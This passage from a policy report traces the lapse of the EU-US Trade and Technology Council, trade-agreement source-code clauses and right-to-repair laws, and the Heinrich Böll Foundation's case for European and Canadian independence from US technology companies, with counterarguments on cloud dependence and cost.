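The council last met in Leuven in April 2024. Eunews (2024) reported that both sides said they would use the election period to reflect on lessons and possible ways forward. Maroš Šefčovič, who became the EU's trade commissioner, offered Washington a "revamped" council. When he visited in March 2025, reportedly with a proposal to abolish tariffs on all industrial goods, the US national security adviser did not receive him.

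That month PISM noted that the council had already missed at least one scheduled meeting, and expected the new administration to ignore it without abolishing it. By May 2025 Institut Montaigne considered the council "effectively defunct", although neither side had declared it over. Some technical exchanges on export controls had continued into the first months of Trump's term.

Trade talks continued elsewhere, mostly about tariffs. The EU and the United States issued a joint statement on tariffs in 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs, which raised doubts about whether the deal was still valid, as Peggy Corlin reported in *EU Commission urges MEPs to vote through EU-US deal despite fresh tariffs* (2026). The EU still adopted two regulations in June to carry out its side of the deal, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs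 deal* (2026). On 30 November the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined EU trade ministers by video to discuss cooperation, as the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) records.

The chaos scenario, in the version where the council ended abruptly in 2025, was therefore the closest of the office's three. Belton and Gruenig had allowed that other transatlantic talks might survive the council, and some did. They were wrong mainly about how the council would end. They had imagined the two sides withdrawing or deciding to stop, but the meetings simply did not resume. PISM predicted this more exactly, though it wrote two months later, after Trump's first weeks in office.

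Policies are still converging without the forum. Mark Scott's *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) says that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety, even as they trust each other less. Scott regards Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, more than any quarrel over technology, as the turning point for European officials. The mistrust also affects new proposals. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (November 2026) reported that Europeans were wary of Washington's plan to expand its own AI alliance.

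### Source code clauses and the right to repair

The office continued to support transatlantic work on trade rules after the council lapsed. In November 2025 the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a network of more than 75 consumer and digital rights groups, published *Source Code*, a report it had commissioned from Anthony Rosborough. The foundation's Washington and Brussels offices supported the research. Rosborough, who teaches law and computer science at Dalhousie University in Canada, examines how trade agreements could weaken right-to-repair laws.

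Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. A computer translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a device runs. Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding access to a foreign company's source code as a condition for selling its software, or products that contain it. These rules follow a clause in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement. Governments that break them may face a formal dispute and trade sanctions.

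EU rules for smartphones and repair laws in New York, Minnesota and Colorado require manufacturers to share certain software tools, because independent repairers often need them to find a fault, calibrate a new part or make a device accept it. If someone replaces an iPhone's screen without Apple's tools, for example, the phone may disable its automatic colour adjustment and show a warning. These laws do not generally require manufacturers to share source code, and New York's expressly protects trade secrets.

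Rosborough argues that manufacturers could still use the trade clauses against them, because some of the clauses are very broad. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects any "algorithm" expressed in source code, which it defines as a sequence of steps to solve a problem or obtain a result. A company could claim that a repair tool reveals such steps. The EU's agreement with Japan covers the source code of software "contained in a product", which might support a similar claim about a device's built-in software.

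The exceptions in the agreements offer limited help. The North American agreement lets a regulator obtain code for a "specific" investigation. The EU's 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore has a broader exception, which lets authorities demand code to enforce laws that serve legitimate public aims. Rosborough doubts that even this wording would protect repair laws, because they require companies to give tools to customers and independent workshops, not just to a regulator.

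The danger is still largely hypothetical. Rosborough found no evidence that manufacturers had used the Japanese clause to obstruct a repair law. A trade agreement does not automatically cancel a national law. The more likely effect is that a government weakens its law, or never proposes a strong one, to avoid a dispute. TACD's own summary, *Taking Barriers to Access to Right to Repair Down*, goes beyond the evidence in claiming that repair laws require access to source code and that trade rules "overrule" them.

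Rosborough would prefer governments to drop the clauses, and TACD recommends the same to the EU and the United States. Failing that, he wants explicit exceptions for repair, maintenance and consumer safety. He sees an opportunity in American policy because the Biden administration withdrew its support for source code rules in World Trade Organization talks in October 2023, to leave room for domestic regulation. The text that emerged from the talks in 2024 has no such clause.

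Rosborough mentions AI only in passing. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, the Commission's trade department reportedly urged colleagues to limit regulators' access to source code because of the EU's trade agreement with Britain. He uses the case to show that a trade commitment can shape a law before anyone brings a dispute. The adopted act lets authorities see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to check compliance and if other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Rosborough also argues that algorithms now affect society and democracy too much for negotiators to restrict what lawmakers may inspect.

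He does not develop the point for AI, but his reasoning would also apply to audits of AI systems. An exception for specific investigations might not cover a law that required routine inspection of every high-risk system, and an exception written for regulators would not help independent researchers. It is also unclear whether the words "source code" and "algorithm" cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine much of its behaviour.

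## The case for independence from US technology companies

The Washington office changed its advice to Europe as the Trade and Technology Council was lapsing. In 2023 Drew Mitnick wanted the EU and the United States to carry out their AI rules together. From late 2024 he described a group of American technology leaders as a danger to democracy on both sides of the Atlantic. By September 2025 he and a colleague were calling for technological sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to run essential digital services without depending on foreign companies or governments.

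### The tech right

On 7 October 2024, a month before the US presidential election, the Green European Journal published Mitnick's essay *The Tech Right*. The title refers to rich Silicon Valley investors and executives, such as Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who had moved towards Donald Trump. Mitnick thought they acted partly from self-interest, since they stood to gain from lower capital gains taxes and from competition rules that let them sell start-ups at a profit. But he also thought their beliefs were sincere. Thiel, for example, had said he no longer considered freedom and democracy compatible.

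Mitnick gave two main reasons why the group had become so active. Republican leaders were eager to adopt its priorities, and the party's 2024 platform included plans to deregulate AI and cryptocurrency. Higher interest rates and Chinese competition had also led investors to put more money into defence companies such as the weapons maker Anduril, which earn a steady income from government contracts.

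The group opposed even Biden's fairly mild executive order on AI and was preparing the ground for Trump to overturn it. Sacks had condemned American support for Ukraine at the Republican convention, and both he and Musk questioned whether NATO should continue to exist. After Musk bought Twitter, now X, the company fired most of its trust and safety staff and left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Mitnick argued that it was undemocratic to let one unaccountable person make decisions about content that could harm millions.

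Mitnick described divisions within the tech right. Musk, who has a Tesla factory in Shanghai, opposed tariffs on Chinese-made electric cars, while others talked of preparing for war with China. Mitnick also thought the European Commission should be careful about applying the Digital Services Act to matters outside the EU. He drew this lesson from a letter that Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, sent Musk about his duties under the law just before Musk interviewed Trump.

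The essay urges Europe and the United States to confront the tech right, but it does not propose replacing American technology. A closing note says the essay reflects the author's views, not the foundation's.

In *Reining in the US 'tech-industrial complex'* (2025), Clotilde Bômont of the EU Institute for Security Studies concludes that economics shapes technology companies' loyalties more than ideology does, which gives the EU some room to exploit differences between them and the White House. She reports that technology companies and their leaders gave nearly $268 million to Trump's 2024 campaign, but more than $240 million of that came from Musk, who fell out with Trump publicly the following year. Trump's officials also pledged to continue the competition cases against Meta and Google that they had inherited from Biden.

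### "Disrupted Alliance"

In November 2024 the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Washington site published an article by Sabine Muscat, Mitnick's predecessor, on the idea of a "Euro Stack". A stack is the set of layers behind a digital service, from chips and data centres to the software people use. Muscat asked whether building these layers as public infrastructure could make the EU more independent of the United States and of the market logic of large technology companies.

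Jan Philipp Albrecht, the foundation's co-president in Berlin, argued instead in his January 2025 column *Trump and big tech* that Europe's sovereignty depended on enforcing the laws it already had, above all the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. He wrote that American technology leaders were attacking these laws out of "panic" because they could see that the EU was serious about enforcement, and that the attacks would continue without a decisive European response.

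Albrecht also spoke at "Disrupted Alliance", an online discussion that the Washington office held on 1 April 2025 with Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group. The other speakers were Rishab Bailey of Public Citizen, Rebecca Williams of the American Civil Liberties Union and Anna Lenhart of George Washington University, and Mitnick moderated. Mitnick also moderated a Heinrich Böll Foundation interview event on the tech right and Europe with Lenhart, a former White House technology adviser.

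*Disrupted Alliance* (2025), the Heinrich Böll Foundation's announcement of a panel, stated that Trump, Vice President JD Vance, Musk and other technology leaders had "rejected common goals with Europe on digital policy". It accused them of using the threat of tariffs to make Europe deregulate, so that hate speech could spread and large companies could act as gatekeepers over digital markets. It also noted that Musk had endorsed the far-right AfD in Germany's election. The panel included no one from a technology company or the US government, so it was better suited to planning a response than to testing the announcement's premise.

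### The "tech firewall"

Mitnick set out the case for independence most fully with Teresa Eder, who directs the Washington office's foreign and security policy programme. The Heinrich Böll Foundation published their commentary, *Canada and Europe need to build a firewall against US tech coercion*, on 17 September 2025, after it had appeared in the Canadian *Perspectives Journal*. The "tech firewall" is a metaphor for domestic technology and shared rules that would protect Canada and Europe from American pressure.

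Mitnick and Eder begin by arguing that giving way to the US on technology only invites more demands. Under pressure from Washington, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to drop a tax on large digital companies. The EU accepted a trade framework, and within days the Trump administration was again attacking European technology policy.

Mitnick and Eder then argue that Washington can make such demands partly because its allies depend on American technology. US companies provide over 70 percent of Europe's cloud services, the computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet. An International Criminal Court prosecutor lost access to his email account after US sanctions, and Musk cut off Ukrainians' internet access at crucial moments of the war. They think Trump could use this kind of control to force trade commitments, or even territorial concessions if relations broke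 down into armed conflict.

The commentary proposes public investment and purchasing. A "Buy Canadian" policy would direct government contracts to domestic technology companies, and an industrial policy like the one for oil and gas would help those companies grow. Governments could also adopt or fund open-source tools, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. The commentary's examples are the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon and the Swiss AI model Apertus.

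Finally, Canada and Europe should work together. They could share lessons, coordinate enforcement of their technology rules, align their work on open-source technology and defend common principles in international bodies. Mitnick and Eder believe the United States' retreat from multilateral institutions has left a gap that Canada and Europe could fill.

Some of the examples fit the argument better than others. Bluesky is an American company, although its open design makes it easier for others to run their own versions. Apertus is open about how it was trained, and Mitnick and Eder repeat its developers' claim that it complies with European law and protects copyrighted material better, but neither point shows that it works as well as ChatGPT. Meta blocked news in Canada in response to a Canadian law, so that decision, which the commentary blames for worse disinformation, shows the power of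 a dominant platform but not coercion by Washington.

Most of the opposing arguments come from people writing about European policy in general rather than responding to Mitnick and Eder. They disagree about whether Washington would use its control over technology, whether other services can match American ones, and whether concessions reduce the pressure.

### The danger of a cut-off

The commentary's figure for the cloud market is sound. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone hold 70 percent of the European market, and smaller US companies hold part of the rest. The European Commission also cited around 70 percent for the cloud and AI market in an answer to the European Parliament (2026). The Commission itself is even more dependent. Tech Policy Press' *Europe tried to take control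 of its digital stack in 2025* reports that only 1 percent of its cloud runs on a European provider, the French company OVHcloud.

US companies' large market share lets Washington apply pressure, but it does not prove that Washington will do so. In Mitnick and Eder's account, the Starlink example concerns a decision by Musk, who owns the satellite network, rather than by the US government. The court prosecutor's case is closer to what they fear, because it followed from US sanctions. Microsoft has said it did not stop or suspend its services to the court as an institution. Even if that is true, a measure aimed at one official disrupted his work at an international court in the Netherlands.

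The Washington think tank CSIS describes how a larger cut-off might happen in *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* (2025). The United States could ask cloud companies to cut Denmark's access during a confrontation over Greenland. It could also try to stop Dutch exports of chipmaking equipment to China through sanctions and export controls, some of which apply to goods made abroad with American technology. CSIS presents both as possibilities but sees strong reasons against them. It argues that even threatening to use a "kill switch" would be a far bigger escalation than tariffs and could permanently drive European customers away from American companies.

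Companies have tried to reassure those customers. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and to store backup data in Switzerland. CSIS also mentions suggestions that services would keep running for at least six months after such an order, which would leave time for diplomacy. The promise to go to court is useful only if the courts rule quickly and in the company's favour.

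Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, thinks Europe should use its market to get firmer commitments. In an article for CEPA, he proposed "Europeanizing" the big American cloud providers. They would get full market access if they stored data locally, did research in Europe and followed EU security rules. This would turn a dependency into domestic capacity without cutting Europe off from the best tools.

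Supporters of independence argue that a foreign government may still be able to give orders to the owner of a data centre in Frankfurt. Green members of the European Parliament wanted a definition of cloud infrastructure that requires full EU jurisdiction and no dependence on other countries, according to heise online's *Digital liberation*. Ilves' plan would probably protect Europe if a supplier chose to leave, but less well if the supplier's own government ordered it to stop.

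Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Tech Policy Press that Trump is almost as willing as China has long been to use dependencies as a weapon. The United States has punished people over European technology policy. It barred the leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, from entering the country, and a European Parliament report condemned the ban. But entry bans and tariffs do not work through technology, so European cloud services would not have protected HateAid's leaders or Canada's digital tax. Mitnick and Eder's firewall would mainly protect against interference with data and services.

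### The cost of replacing American services

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni are among the most vocal opponents of a complete break with US technology. They fear that a deeper rift could cost Europe American support for Ukraine and NATO, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy* (2026), first published in German on the Berlin headquarters' site. Lithuania's economy minister says his country needs American digital and cybersecurity technology to withstand Russia, and his Latvian colleague says most European companies are not at the level of their US counterparts.

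The foundation's analysis accepts much of this. It says that American technology "simply works better" and that some European products are more vulnerable to security breaches. Mitnick and Eder discuss neither problem. A government that moved its records to a less secure provider might protect them from the US government but make them easier for Russian hackers to steal.

European providers are also much smaller. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29 percent to 15 percent by 2022 and has stayed there. American companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which Synergy calls "an impossible hill to climb" for anyone challenging their lead. In November, Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) still described the European alternatives as growing but a fraction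 of the size of the American companies.

Supporters of independence answer that Europe does not have to replace all US technology. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Get over your X* recommends starting where the risk of coercion is greatest, in space, chips, cloud computing and AI, without building an entirely separate set of technologies. Synergy's own account allows for a limited version of this, because European cloud companies already serve customers with particular local needs. A court or a health ministry could be such a customer. Replacing US chips and advanced AI would be much harder.

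The EU has begun to use public purchasing in the way Mitnick and Eder suggest. Christine Abdalla Mikhaeil writes in *Cloud tech outages* that in April 2026 the Commission awarded a contract for cloud services that meet its sovereignty criteria to Post Telecom of Luxembourg, StackIT of Germany, Scaleway of France and Proximus of Belgium. The contract is worth up to €180 million over six years, an amount the American companies invest in Europe in less than two days at the rate Synergy gives.

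In June the Commission presented a wider package to reduce dependence on American technology, according to PYMNTS's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Plan to Reduce Reliance on US Providers* (2026). The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims, among other things, to increase computing capacity in the EU and make the supply of cloud services more resilient, particularly for the public sector, according to a Commission document published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). To justify its plans, the Commission cites *The future of European competitiveness*, which estimates the gap in infrastructure investment at around €75 billion until 2030.

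The American companies have good reason to dispute the benefits. *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions* (Hale, 2026) reports that a technology lobby group called the Commission's figures far off the mark. CSIS, which has less at stake, also expects de-risking to be difficult and costly in the short term. Government contracts cannot provide the deeper capital markets and better bankruptcy laws that CSIS thinks Europe needs so that investors will take more risks on new companies.

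Member states disagree on how far to go. France wants strong preferences for European products. The Industrial Accelerator Act, which the Commission presented in March 2026, sets minimum shares of European components in construction, electric vehicles and some climate technologies, but leaves out semiconductors and AI. Germany and others prefer "Made with Europe", which would include partners such as Canada, Britain and Norway. Mitnick and Eder's proposal is similar. The Berlin analysis describes the idea as attractive but raises questions about who would lead such an alliance, who would pay and how binding it would be in the next crisis. The commentary does not answer these questions for Canada and Europe either.

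### Whether concessions reduce the pressure

The Canadian example is well supported. The law professor Michael Geist wrote in July 2025 that the Canadian government had "caved" to US pressure after years of dismissing warnings that the tax would bring retaliation. Geist (2026) describes American trade pressure on Canadian digital policy continuing after Canada dropped the tax, and expects another dispute over a planned ban on social media for children under 16. However, Geist blames part of the trouble on Canada's own strategy, while Mitnick and Eder treat it almost entirely as coercion.

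The EU had a similar experience. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, it accepted a 15 percent US tariff on its goods without imposing an equivalent one, and promised to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. Four days later, according to Bômont, Trump threatened further sanctions against any state that regulated American technology companies.

Before that threat, Ronan Murphy of CEPA had seen signs of a possible "tech truce". The trade deal did not mention digital taxes or regulation and spared semiconductors from tariffs. Trump's AI plan also shared some features with European policy, such as faster adoption of AI in the public sector and protected spaces for testing new systems. Murphy argued that the United States needs Europe in its competition with China, not least because Europe makes the lithography machines that produce advanced chips. The truce did not last, although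 he was right that the two sides still had shared interests.

The European Policy Centre's *Doubling down, not backing down* takes a harder line than Mitnick and Eder. It says the Trump administration will exploit any sign of weakness, and recommends that the EU be ready to ban platforms that break its rules, split up monopolies and use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure, for instance with heavy taxes on American technology companies. The Commission would have to propose using it, and at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, would have to agree. That could be difficult because some governments fear losing American support against Russia.

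The pressure continued after Canada and the EU made concessions, but this does not show that the concessions increased it, as the commentary implies, because nobody can say what Trump would have done if they had refused. Governments that defend their rules also face retaliation. In August 2025 the Washington office published an analysis by Alexandre Arns Gonzales and Jonas Valente, who argued that Trump had raised tariffs on Brazil partly to make it relax its rules for large technology companies. The Brazilian government objected strongly, but its resistance had not protected it from the tariffs.

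European governments also have their own reasons to loosen technology rules. In an analysis the Washington office published in December 2025, Sophie al Mutawaly wrote that economic nationalism and AI spending had led the EU and the United States to compete for innovation instead of managing risks together. In her view, large technology companies gain from this while the public bears the risks. Buying from European companies would not by itself prevent that, since they may also ask for weaker rules.

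### Cooperation that remains possible

Mitnick and Eder say little about how Europe might still work with Washington. Frances Burwell and Kenneth Propp, who agree with much of their diagnosis, are more specific. In *Digital sovereignty* (2026), they find that the Trump administration's hostility has sped up Europe's efforts to become independent, and warn that further conflict could endanger a trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion.

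Antonio Calcara rules out a grand agreement on AI for now. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), written for the Atlantic Council, he blames unpredictable US export controls, divisions within Europe over China, and Washington's habit of neglecting its allies' interests, a habit he also sees in the Biden years. He considers older types of chips more promising, because both sides have manufacturers to protect and want to stop China from flooding the market. He also recommends regular talks and joint planning so that neither side surprises the other.

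Bômont wants the EU to rely less on American companies and keep enforcing its laws, but also to work with the United States on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. She argues that the EU should first strengthen its own capabilities and obtain guarantees that Washington will not use the EU's dependence against it. She names the Trade and Technology Council as one channel for cooperation, although it had already lapsed.
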